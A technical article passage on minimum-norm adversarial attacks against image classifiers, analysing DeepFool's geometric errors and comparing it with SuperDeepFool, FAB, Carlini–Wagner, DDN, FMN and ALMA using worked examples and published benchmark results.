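A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, its end point could be moved slightly along the boundary to come closer to the input, so a shorter perturbation would exist. The logit gap changes fastest at right angles to the boundary, so the perturbation should be parallel to the gradient of the gap where it meets the boundary. The cosine of the angle between them should therefore be 1, ignoring the sign.

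DeepFool does not ensure that its perturbation ends on the decision boundary or aligns with the gradient there. It stops at the first point with a new label, which may lie well beyond the boundary (over-perturbation). It also takes its directions from gradients at points along the way, which may differ from the gradient at the boundary (misalignment).

### One step inside an ellipse

Take the ellipse from the earlier example, with the sign of the score reversed so that it is positive inside:

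f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂²

At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −4), whose squared length is 20. DeepFool's first step is (0.2, 0.4), with length 0.447. This step reaches (1.2, 0.9), where the score is −0.68, so the label has changed and the loop stops.

The step is too long because the score falls faster than the gradient at the start predicts. At a distance s along the step, the score is

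2 − 4.47s − 3.4s²

The linearisation keeps only the first two terms, whose sum reaches zero at s = 0.447. With the third term included, the score reaches zero at s = 0.353.

A line search finds this crossing by shortening the perturbation along its own direction. It tests the midpoint between the input and the end point, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten repetitions locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the perturbation's original length, and each takes one forward pass through the network and no gradient computation. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first.

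| Perturbation | End point | Length | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool with the 2% overshoot | (1.204, 0.908) | 0.456 | 30% |
| DeepFool without it | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.447 | 28% |
| After line search | (1.158, 0.815) | 0.353 | 0.9% |
| Minimal | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 | – |

The small excess that remains after the line search comes from the perturbation's direction. The gradient turns slightly between the input and the boundary, so the perturbation meets the boundary at 7° from the normal. The line search cannot correct this because it changes only the perturbation's length.

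Over-perturbation can occur even where the boundary is flat, as when DeepFool uses probabilities instead of logits.

### What a wrong angle costs

If the boundary is flat, a perturbation that ends on it at an angle α from the normal is longer than the minimal one by a factor of 1/cos α. Curvature changes this. Let R be the boundary's radius of curvature, the radius of the circle that fits it best near the end point, and d the true distance. For a small α, measured in radians, the relative excess is about

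(α²/2) · R/(R − d) if the boundary curves around the input

(α²/2) · R/(R + d) if it curves away from the input

The same angle makes the estimate exceed the true distance by more in the first case than in the second. For the starting point (1, 0.5), which is inside the ellipse, R is about 2.7 and the formula gives an excess of 0.9%, as in the table.

The earlier run from (3, 2), outside the ellipse, is an example of the second case. The iteration converged to the boundary from outside, so the overshoot was the only over-perturbation, but the total perturbation met the boundary at 37° to the normal. That angle would make the perturbation 26% too long on a flat boundary, but the excess was only 6% here because the ellipse curves away.

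A perturbation can also pass both tests without being minimal. At (1, 0), inside the ellipse, the gradient points exactly along the horizontal axis. DeepFool moves along this axis, and a line search then brings the point back to (2, 0), at distance 1. The perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, but the boundary point (1.33, 0.75) is only 0.82 from (1, 0).

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that where the boundary curves around the input, a point on it can be the closest one only if the radius of curvature there exceeds the point's distance from the input. At the end point, (2, 0), the radius is 0.5 and the distance is 1, so points just above and below it on the ellipse are closer to the input.

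### The two tests on undefended networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied both tests to DeepFool on CIFAR-10. For the first, they scaled its perturbations for 1,000 images by each of a hundred factors between 0 and 1 and counted how many still changed the label of a ResNet-18. If the perturbations ended on the boundary, the count would drop as soon as the factor fell below 1. With a 2% overshoot, it would drop at about 0.98. The count dropped sharply only near 0.9, so many of the perturbations were about a tenth longer than they needed to be to cross the boundary in the same direction.

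On a WRN-28-10, a much wider residual network with ordinary training, line search reduced the typical perturbation length from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool, the improved method that the same paper introduces, reached 0.09. Line search therefore removed only about 30% of the excess over SuperDeepFool, compared with 97% of the excess in the ellipse example, so most of the excess on this network comes from the perturbation's direction.

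For the second test, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computed the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point:

| Network | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 27° |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 78° |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 82° |

The large angles for the two deeper networks were measured at the end point of the whole perturbation, which is some way beyond the boundary. The gradient may have turned further by then, so these values may overstate the angle at the boundary. In the ellipse example the difference is small, with 8° at the end point and 7° at the boundary. It may be large in a deep network, whose gradient can change abruptly over a short distance.

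The lengths also suggest that the true angles are smaller. If the boundary of the WRN-28-10 were flat and the perturbation were at 78° to its normal (a cosine of 0.21), the line-searched length of 0.16 would imply a true distance of 0.034. None of the seven attacks that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran on this architecture had a median length below 0.09. Either the angle at the boundary is much smaller than 78°, or the boundary is strongly curved, or all the attacks miss much shorter perturbations.

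The paper's histogram of cosines for ResNet-18 avoids this problem, because a line search first moved each perturbation's end point back to the boundary. DeepFool's cosines were still not concentrated near 1, so the misalignment is real. The table is better evidence of a difference between networks than of the size of the angle in any one network.

### Comparison with a much longer search

Measuring the excess directly requires a good substitute for the true distance. Brau and colleagues computed one with a slow penalty method like that of Szegedy and colleagues. They tried twelve penalty weights in turn, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. This took between 30,000 and 51,000 evaluations of the network per image, whereas DeepFool needed two or three per class.

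The slow method occasionally lost to a faster one. For each image, Brau and colleagues therefore took the shortest perturbation found by the penalty method, DeepFool or DDN, another minimum-norm attack. They call the result the ground truth. The table compares its average length with DeepFool's on four undefended networks:

| Dataset and network | Images | DeepFool | Reference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
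| MNIST, LeNet | 8,775 | 1.526 | 1.172 | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 6,038 | 0.318 | 0.255 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 5,424 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 22% |
| German traffic signs, MicronNet | 5,485 | 1.516 | 1.204 | 26% |

These averages include only images that the network classified correctly, on which the algorithms converged, and whose reference distance was at most 2.0 (MNIST and traffic signs) or 0.5 (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). These criteria kept most of the 10,000 test images for MNIST but little more than half for CIFAR-10.

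The reference distances are themselves upper bounds, so "ground truth" is too strong a name for them. Each is the length of the shortest perturbation that any attack in a pool finds for an image. Scionis and colleagues use the same construction and call it an empirical "attack frontier". Adding an attack to the pool can only lower these distances, so DeepFool's true excess is at least as large as the table shows. Being certain of the true distance requires formal verification, which Carlini, Katz and colleagues used in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) to construct adversarial examples with a proof that no closer one exists.

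### Why other comparisons find larger gaps

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report much larger gaps than the 22% to 30% excess that Brau and colleagues found. DeepFool's median distances were about three times as long as the best ones, which came from SuperDeepFool. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's median was 0.26 for a WRN-28-10 and 0.29 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DeepFool's median was 0.31 and SuperDeepFool's was 0.09.

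One possible reason is that Brau and colleagues left out images far from the boundary. Linearisation becomes less accurate with distance, so this probably made DeepFool look better. But it is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the median distance in the WRN-28-10 test was 0.09. At least half of those images would have fallen within the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, if both papers measured pixels on the same scale.

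DeepFool itself did worse in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' experiments than in Brau and colleagues', so a weak reference is not the main reason for the difference either. Both papers also ran DDN. Brau and colleagues found that DeepFool's average on CIFAR-10 was only 2% longer than DDN's. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' experiments, DeepFool's median on the WRN-28-10 was twice DDN's, even though they gave DDN a tenth as many steps.

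The networks are a more likely cause. Brau and colleagues used small networks, and the cosines above show much better alignment on LeNet than on the deeper architectures. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also found a smaller gap on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with medians of 0.15 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool. The choice of network may also explain why other methods generally found perturbations very similar to DeepFool's in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), which therefore relies on DeepFool for its experiments.

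The program used to run DeepFool also affects the estimate. For DeepFool without line search on an undefended WRN-28-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a typical perturbation length of 0.19 in one table and 0.26 in another. They do not explain the difference, which changes the gap from a factor of 2.1 to 2.9.

Cinà and colleagues' optimality score compares the area under an attack's robustness–perturbation curve with the area under the curve for the best perturbations found by any attack. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox software library but 32.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), both near the bottom of the ℓ2 ranking.

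If the best distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and an attack finds distances k times as long, its score is 1/k. A score of 40.6% would then mean distances about 2.5 times as long as the best ones, not 40.6% longer. Failures also lower the score, and ART's version failed on 15% of the images, compared with 1.4% for Foolbox's. Four of the five networks in this average have defences, so the average is weak evidence about undefended networks.

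### A guarantee for a straight search

How far can a gradient-based estimate be from the true distance? Brau and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler method than DeepFool. It computes the gradient once, at the input, and follows that direction in a straight line until the first crossing of the boundary. Let t be the length of this line and d the true distance. For every angle α between 0° and 45° there is a radius σ such that, for all inputs within σ of the boundary,

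d ≤ t ≤ 2cos(α) · d

The first inequality holds because the line ends on the boundary, and every boundary point is at least d from the input. The proof of the second inequality, for two classes, has four steps. Let p be the boundary point nearest to the input, and let the tangent plane at p be horizontal, with the input directly above p at height d.

1. Close to the boundary, the gradient at the input points almost the same way as the gradient at p. Within some radius σ₁, the angle between them is less than α, so the line descends at an angle of less than α from the vertical.
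2. Seen from close up, the boundary is almost flat. For a chosen β between 0 and 1, and any d below some radius σ₂, the part of the boundary within d of p stays within βd of the tangent plane.
3. The line has certainly crossed the boundary once it is βd below the plane. To get there it has to descend by (1 + β)d, which takes a length of at most (1 + β)d / cos α.
4. The point it reaches must still be within d of p, where step 2 applies. This is the case if β is at most cos 2α. With β = cos 2α, the sum 1 + β equals 2cos²α, and the length is at most 2cos(α) · d.

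The factor 2cos α lies between 1.41 and 2. A larger α gives a smaller factor, even though it allows a worse direction, because β then has to be smaller and the boundary flatter.

The radius depends on the size of the gradient relative to its rate of change. Let m be the smallest gradient norm near the boundary, and M the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which limits how fast the gradient can change. Brau and colleagues show that

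σ₁ ≥ (1 − cos α) · m/(2M)

σ₂ ≥ 2cos(2α) · m/M

and σ is the smaller of σ₁ and σ₂. (The printed proof of the first bound confuses ℓ1 and ℓ2 lengths, but the same argument carried out in ℓ2 gives the bound with room to spare.) The two right-hand sides are equal at an angle of about 43°, where the factor is 1.461 and the radius is at least 0.135 · m/M. This choice gives the largest radius that the two bounds can guarantee. For a linear classifier M is zero, and the radius is infinite.

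On the ellipse, M is 8 and m is slightly below 4, which gives a radius of about 0.065. The input (1, 0.5) is more than five times that distance from the boundary, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The straight search was still only 0.9% too long. The error can be this small outside the radius because the bound allows for the worst direction and the worst place on the boundary.

The theorem does not apply to DeepFool's path in general, because the path can bend and may end beyond the boundary. With two classes, the theorem puts an upper limit on DeepFool's error only when the algorithm stops after one step and a line search then finds the first crossing, as in the example from (1, 0.5).

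### Assumptions and measured radii

The proof assumes that the score f has derivatives of every order, is positive everywhere outside some large ball, and has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. The second assumption keeps the boundary bounded, and one can satisfy it by changing f far from the data.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that its curvature is therefore zero or undefined everywhere. Measurements of curvature on such networks use differences between nearby gradients, which in effect replaces the boundary with a smooth approximation. Brau and colleagues also assume a smooth function in place of the real network. But the more closely a smooth function follows the kinks, the faster its gradient has to turn there, which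 makes M larger and the guaranteed radius smaller.

Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the radius from data. With several classes, they ran the straight search once towards each rival class and kept the shortest result. They then looked for images on which t was more than 1.461 times the reference distance, and took the distance of the closest such image as the radius:

| Dataset | Estimated radius | Images within it |
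|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 970 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 852 |
| German traffic signs | 0.58 | 745 |

Within these radii, the true distance should be at least t/1.461. For example, if the straight search on a CIFAR-10 image gives t = 0.10, the true distance is at most 0.10, which is within the radius, so it should be at least 0.10/1.461 ≈ 0.068.

The radii are estimated from a random 60% of the test images, so the bound does not certify safety. Another image closer to the boundary could violate it, which means the estimated radius can be too large but not too small. Depending on the dataset, between 0.12% and 0.54% of the images within the radius did violate the bound, with a reference distance below t/1.461.

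Most images lie outside these radii, where the straight search can be much worse. On CIFAR-10 its average was 0.483, 71% above the reference and 40% above DeepFool's. DeepFool was also better on Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs, so recomputing the gradient helped more there than ending exactly on the boundary. On MNIST the straight search did slightly better, averaging 1.467 against DeepFool's 1.526.

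### How curved real boundaries are

The theorem would guarantee only a tiny radius for a real network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that, for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the norm of the Hessian is on average 74 times the norm of the gradient. Substituting 1/74 for m/M gives a radius of 0.0018, about a fiftieth of the median distance of 0.09 on the WRN-28-10. The theorem uses the largest Hessian and the smallest gradient, so the guaranteed radius would probably be even smaller.

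Gradient methods work at much greater distances than this because the norm of the Hessian measures curvature only in the most curved direction. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary near data points is flat in most directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows the same pattern for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose boundary is close to flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

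But Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments found that the classifier is most vulnerable in those few directions, so they are the ones that matter to an attack. The 2026 measurements by Paiton and colleagues agree. For each CIFAR-10 image, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, and measured its curvature within the space those directions span. The boundary was much more curved there than in spaces spanned by random directions. It was also more curved, on average, at points near an image than at points on the way from one test image to another.

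Paiton and colleagues found that in naturally trained networks, the boundary near an image curves away from it when averaged over directions, as it does for an input outside the ellipse. This helps DeepFool, because a given error in the angle then lengthens the perturbation less than it would on a flat boundary. However, every boundary point they measured also had directions in which the boundary curves around the image, and there the same error lengthens the perturbation more.

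## Methods that find smaller perturbations

A line search removes the excess length from a DeepFool perturbation but doesn't change its direction, which causes most of the error on deep networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues designed SuperDeepFool to correct both the length and the direction. It keeps DeepFool's step and adds one more projection.

### SuperDeepFool

Let x₀ be the original image. The algorithm works as follows:

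1. Run DeepFool from the current point, which is x₀ at the start, until the label changes. Call the end point x̃.
2. At x̃, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit.
3. Project the total perturbation x̃ − x₀ onto w, and apply the result to the original image: x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) w.
4. If x still has the original label, go back to 1 and continue from x. Otherwise stop, and shorten the perturbation with a line search.

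The formula in step 3 is exact for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through x̃ at right angles to w. Unlike DeepFool's steps, the added projection uses the gradient at the boundary and measures from the original image.

On the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 from the earlier examples, DeepFool moves from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9), a perturbation of (0.2, 0.4) with length 0.447. The gradient at the end point points along (1, 3), and projecting the perturbation onto it gives (0.14, 0.42). The result still changes the label, so the loop stops, and a line search shortens the perturbation to 0.3496, which is the true distance to four decimal places. A line search without the projection gave 0.353.

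The projection can also turn the perturbation too far. From (3, 2), outside the ellipse, DeepFool converges to (1.96, 0.20). After the projection, DeepFool reaches the boundary at (1.30, 0.76), on the other side of the nearest point, (1.73, 0.51). The perturbation now has length 2.11, slightly more than its length of 2.08 before the projection. Further rounds keep alternating between the two sides of the nearest point. The projected point always lies on a tangent to the ellipse and never inside it, so the printed loop does not end.

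Curvature explains the difference between the two inputs. Suppose DeepFool lands a small distance s to one side of the nearest boundary point, where the radius of curvature is R. The normal there is turned by an angle of about s/R from the normal at the nearest point, so following it from the input over the true distance d ends about sd/R to the side. Each round therefore multiplies the sideways error by about d/R. The error shrinks for the input inside the ellipse, where this factor is 0.13, and grows for the one outside, where it is 1.7.

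Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence results for the DeepFool steps and the projection separately, but say that the combined algorithm still lacks a guarantee. In their experiments, the combined algorithm usually needed no more than five or six iterations, and it changed the predicted label of every image on the undefended networks. A version that targets a chosen class failed on 1.8% of CIFAR-10 images. An implementation should limit the number of iterations and keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

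They also tried other ways of alternating the two operations. SDF(m, n) takes m DeepFool steps and then projects n times, and SDF(∞, 1) is the version described above. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Gradients per image | Median ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.15 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 26 | 0.14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 22 | 0.13 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 30 | 0.11 |
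| SDF(∞, 1) | 32 | 0.10 |

Projecting three times in a row was worse than projecting once. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that projecting repeatedly before reaching the boundary undoes part of DeepFool's progress, because each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle with the gradient, which pulls the image back towards the original. Reaching the boundary first also ensures that each projection starts from a valid adversarial example.

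The projection corrects much of the misalignment on deeper networks. On an undefended WRN-28-10, it raised the average cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point from 0.21 to 0.80. A final line search then reduced the typical perturbation length only from 0.10 to 0.09.

### FAB: a pull towards the original image

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) introduced FAB, an earlier method for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms that was also designed to keep the search close to the original image. They describe DeepFool as very fast but of low quality, because it is designed to reach the boundary quickly and does not favour points near the starting image.

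FAB linearises the boundary at the current point and picks the nearest rival class, as DeepFool does. It then projects two points onto that linearised boundary, the current point and the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. If the current point is at distance a from the linearised boundary and the original image is at distance b, the original's projection gets the weight

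α = a / (a + b), up to a fixed maximum

As the search approaches the boundary, *a* shrinks, which weakens the pull towards the original image. Croce and Hein explain that the linearisation is accurate only near the current point, so the original image may be too far away for its projection to be reliable.

On the ellipse, FAB and DeepFool both step first from (3, 2) to (2.57, 0.85), because the current point is still the original input. DeepFool then projects (2.57, 0.85) onto a new line and reaches (2.18, 0.34). Projecting the original input onto the same line gives (1.90, 0.55), which is much closer to the nearest boundary point. FAB's formula gives this projection a weight of 0.26. If the weight is capped at 0.1, a value Croce and Hein use in an experiment, FAB moves to (2.15, 0.36).

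Once the current point is on the boundary, FAB and SuperDeepFool compute the same projection of the original image. SuperDeepFool moves all the way to this projection, while FAB gives it almost no weight at the boundary.

FAB's projections also keep pixel values within their permitted range. Suppose a two-pixel image (0, 0.9) must be moved to the line 3a + 4b = 5. The ordinary projection is (0.168, 1.124), but pixel values cannot exceed 1. Clipping the second pixel gives (0.168, 1), which falls short of the line. The nearest valid point on the line is (0.333, 1), where a larger change to the first pixel makes up the shortfall. FAB finds this point exactly, with about as much computation as sorting the pixels. If no valid image lies on the linearised boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the permitted range closest to it.

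Each step also overshoots slightly to help the search cross the boundary. When the label changes, FAB records the perturbation if it is the shortest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. This lets it find shorter perturbations as it moves along the boundary, whereas DeepFool stops the first time the label changes.

After a fixed number of iterations, FAB shortens the best perturbation along its own direction. It interpolates linearly between the logit gaps at the two ends of the perturbation and tests the point where the interpolated gap is zero. Three such tests take three forward passes. The user can also restart the search from random points near the original image and keep the shortest perturbation. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change the result of FAB, or of DeepFool when it runs on logits.

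### Methods without a projection onto the boundary

Carlini–Wagner, DDN, FMN and ALMA treat the search as a general optimisation problem. Like DeepFool, they need gradients, but they do not project the image onto a linearised boundary.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returns to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. In its untargeted form, it minimises

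‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(g(x′), 0)

where g is the logit of the original class minus the highest other logit. The second term becomes zero as soon as the altered image x′ reaches the boundary, so there is no reward for going further. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(u) + 1)/2 and searches over u, which can take any value.

The constant c is hard to choose. On the toy classifier of dark and light images, the black image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and the logit gap falls by 5 per unit of distance. If the image has moved a distance s in the best direction, the attack minimises s² + c(5 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. The image therefore reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.4. For any linear classifier, the smallest sufficient c is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the slope of the logit gap, so it depends on the distance that the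 attack is meant to find.

The attack therefore tries many values of c and runs a long optimisation for each. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best value on MNIST varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. They proposed DDN, which has no such constant:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the current image and rescale it to a fixed length.
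2. Add it to the perturbation, which mainly changes the perturbation's direction.
3. If the current image already has a new label, reduce the permitted length ε by a small percentage. Otherwise, increase it by the same percentage.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip the pixels to their valid range, and repeat.

Rescaling the gradient matters because a confident network has a tiny loss gradient at the original image and a much larger one near the boundary. If DDN changes the permitted length by 5% at each step, an image that crosses the boundary every step has its permitted length multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 every two steps, so the length slowly shrinks. At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours.

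FMN, Pintor and colleagues' attack, extends this approach to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (the ℓ0 norm counts how many values change). *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, describes FMN as alternating between two steps. One step changes the perturbation to make the network misclassify the image within the current size limit, and the other reduces the limit as long as the image is misclassified. FMN starts with no limit, so it can first search among perturbations of any size. Pintor and colleagues found that it consistently beat earlier attacks in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but matched them in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

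ALMA uses a penalty like that of Carlini–Wagner but adjusts its weight during a single run. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adapts the augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimisation. That method solves one optimisation problem to convergence, updates the weight (called a multiplier) according to how far the constraint is from being satisfied, and solves again. Because this proved too slow for adversarial examples, ALMA updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step, and smooths the multiplier with a moving average to prevent abrupt changes. ALMA also works with measures of visual similarity that are not norms.

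### Accuracy and cost on undefended networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all these attacks on three large networks with ordinary training: a WRN-28-10 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the median ℓ2 length, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets:

| Attack | WRN-28-10 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
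| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.29 (19) | 0.31 (23) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 (32) | 0.09 (37) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.12 (100) | 0.10 (100) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.14 (100) | 0.10 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.15 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.14 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.15 (91,208) | 0.21 (82,667) |

DeepFool requires the least computation of the attacks but is by far the least accurate. SuperDeepFool needs 60% to 80% more gradients than DeepFool, but only a quarter to just over a third as many as ALMA. On the WRN-28-10, SuperDeepFool takes 0.48 seconds, while ALMA, DDN, FAB and FMN take between 1.4 and 2.4 seconds and Carlini–Wagner takes more than twelve minutes.

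DeepFool ranks last on the WRN-28-10 even if its perturbation length is taken as 0.19, a figure the paper also gives, because no other attack in the table exceeds 0.13. The order of the leading attacks is much less certain. In another test on the same architecture, with 1,000 random images, SuperDeepFool's median was 0.11. That differs from its figure in the table by 0.02, which is as large as its lead over FAB and FMN there. On a small undefended MNIST network, SuperDeepFool and the five other attacks tested all had medians between 1.34 and 1.37, so SuperDeepFool's only advantage was speed.

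The comparison also comes from the people who proposed the winning method, one of whom co-invented DeepFool. They took the reasonable precaution of running ALMA, DDN, FAB and FMN with both 100 and 1,000 iterations and reporting the better result. But DDN's median of 0.17 on ImageNet looks poor for an attack that ranked first among ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet in another benchmark. That ranking is not decisive either, because two of the benchmark's authors co-invented DDN and three of the four networks had defences.

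### AttackBench

For the AttackBench benchmark, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same networks and images. The team includes inventors of ALMA, FMN and DDN, so high ranks for these three attacks should be treated with some caution. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. When an attack reached the limit, the benchmark gave it zero gradients so that it could make no further progress. The benchmark also recorded the shortest successful perturbation found during the run, since some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was shorter.

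To score an attack on a network, AttackBench first takes the shortest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. These distances give the lowest robustness–perturbation curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on clean images, A the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the lowest curve. The optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

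An attack that always matches the shortest known perturbation scores 100%. One that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

The score does not directly measure excess length, because it also depends on how the best distances are spread. If five correctly classified images have best distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, an attack whose perturbations are all twice as long scores 40%. If the best distances are instead 0.1 for four images and 0.6 for the fifth, the same doubling scores 80%, because the one very robust image raises ε₀ and the excess lengths on the other four count for less.

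One of the five CIFAR-10 networks was an undefended WRN-28-10. The ℓ2 results for DeepFool and several other attacks on it were:

| Attack | Program | Score | Success | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Original | 67.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 24 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 67.2% | 100% | 81 | 80 |
| DeepFool | ART | 47.9% | 78.1% | 334 | 1,666 |
| ALMA | Adversarial Library | 98.9% | 100% | 999 | 999 |
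| DDN | Foolbox | 98.0% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FMN | Original | 97.6% | 99.6% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FMN | Foolbox | 66.2% | 100% | 938 | 938 |
| FAB | Original | 96.8% | 100% | 311 | 1,544 |
| Fast gradient sign | Foolbox | 45.5% | 98.6% | 40 | 20 |

This supports the main finding of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues without relying on their experiments. On an undefended network, DeepFool performs much worse than the newer attacks but clearly better than a one-step attack. Under ℓ∞, Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 67.0%, while the best attack scored 99.5%. DeepFool's ℓ2 average over all five networks is much lower, about 41% in Foolbox, mostly because four of them have defences.

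The choice of implementation matters almost as much as the choice of attack. ART's version of DeepFool used its full budget of 2,000 passes, failed on more than a fifth of the images, and scored barely better than the fast gradient sign method. The version in TorchAttacks, another library, has an indexing error that can make it crash when it processes several images at once. Implementation also affects newer attacks. Foolbox's FMN scored slightly below DeepFool, and the scores for Carlini–Wagner ranged from 65.3% in TorchAttacks to 96.0% in the Adversarial Library. Replacing DeepFool with a newer attack therefore may not give a tighter estimate if the implementation is poor.

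DeepFool's advantage in these tests is still its speed. Foolbox's version took 21 seconds, compared with 262 for DDN. The benchmark does not include SuperDeepFool, so it cannot confirm that SuperDeepFool beats ALMA or DDN.

### New variants and uses in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested several changes to DeepFool on undefended networks. The simplest divides every step by a constant γ, which makes the path approach the boundary more gradually. Another, called postMin, starts once the label has changed. It moves the image back by half of the last step, then forwards or backwards by a quarter, an eighth and so on, depending on whether the image still has the new label. Unlike an ordinary line search, it adjusts only the last step.

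The table shows how much each change reduced the average robustness score, compared with the original algorithm, on two reduced versions of ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | Steps divided by 1.3 | postMin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| VGG-19, Mini-ImageNet | 12% | 19% | 25% |

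Shorter steps increased the running time by 8% to 52%. Dang and colleagues also scaled down DeepFool's steps in work on car signals. Used alone, postMin made the search take roughly two to two and a half times as long. Much of the extra time is avoidable because postMin halves the adjustment 39 times, far more than an accurate result requires.

Adding techniques from neural network training did not help DeepFool find smaller perturbations. Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, slightly reduced the number of steps but made the perturbations longer. A variant based on the Adam optimiser needed 1.35 steps on average for ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1.87 for the original, but its perturbations were almost five times as long. DeepFool's step is already calculated to reach the linearised boundary, so adding to it is likely to move the image too far.

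Mikołajczyk and colleagues compared their variants only with the original DeepFool. Their reduction of up to 37% is useful but smaller than that of SuperDeepFool, whose medians were about 65% to 70% below DeepFool's on the three large networks above. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and datasets. Still, such a gap would be expected because postMin cannot correct the direction of the earlier steps.

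Applied work still uses the original algorithm. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), a study of artificial vision systems modelled on the eye, uses it on logits to measure worst-case robustness. The label-recovery method of Morimoto and colleagues also relies on it. *QShield* (2026) calls DeepFool a valuable tool for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability, because its perturbations are smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. That was a good argument in 2015, when there were few alternatives, but the later methods DDN, FMN and ALMA find smaller perturbations than DeepFool does.

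Specialists in robustness evaluation now use other attacks. The pool that Scionis and colleagues assembled in July 2026 contains ALMA, DDN, FMN and four others, but neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool. They tested only defended models, so their selection is weak evidence about which attack is best for an undefended one. One attack in the pool, APGD_min, still uses DeepFool's basic calculation. It is their minimum-norm version of the fixed-budget attack APGD, and it sets the initial size of the perturbation from a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient. The attack then enlarges or reduces this radius at every step, depending on whether the label has changed, so an error in the first estimate need not remain in the final distance.

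## Where the score misleads: defended models and changes of architecture

DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so a larger one can mean either that the decision boundary is farther away or that DeepFool is worse at finding it. DeepFool's accuracy can change whenever two models have different gradients, because it uses the gradients to set both the direction and the length of every step.

### How gradients distort a step

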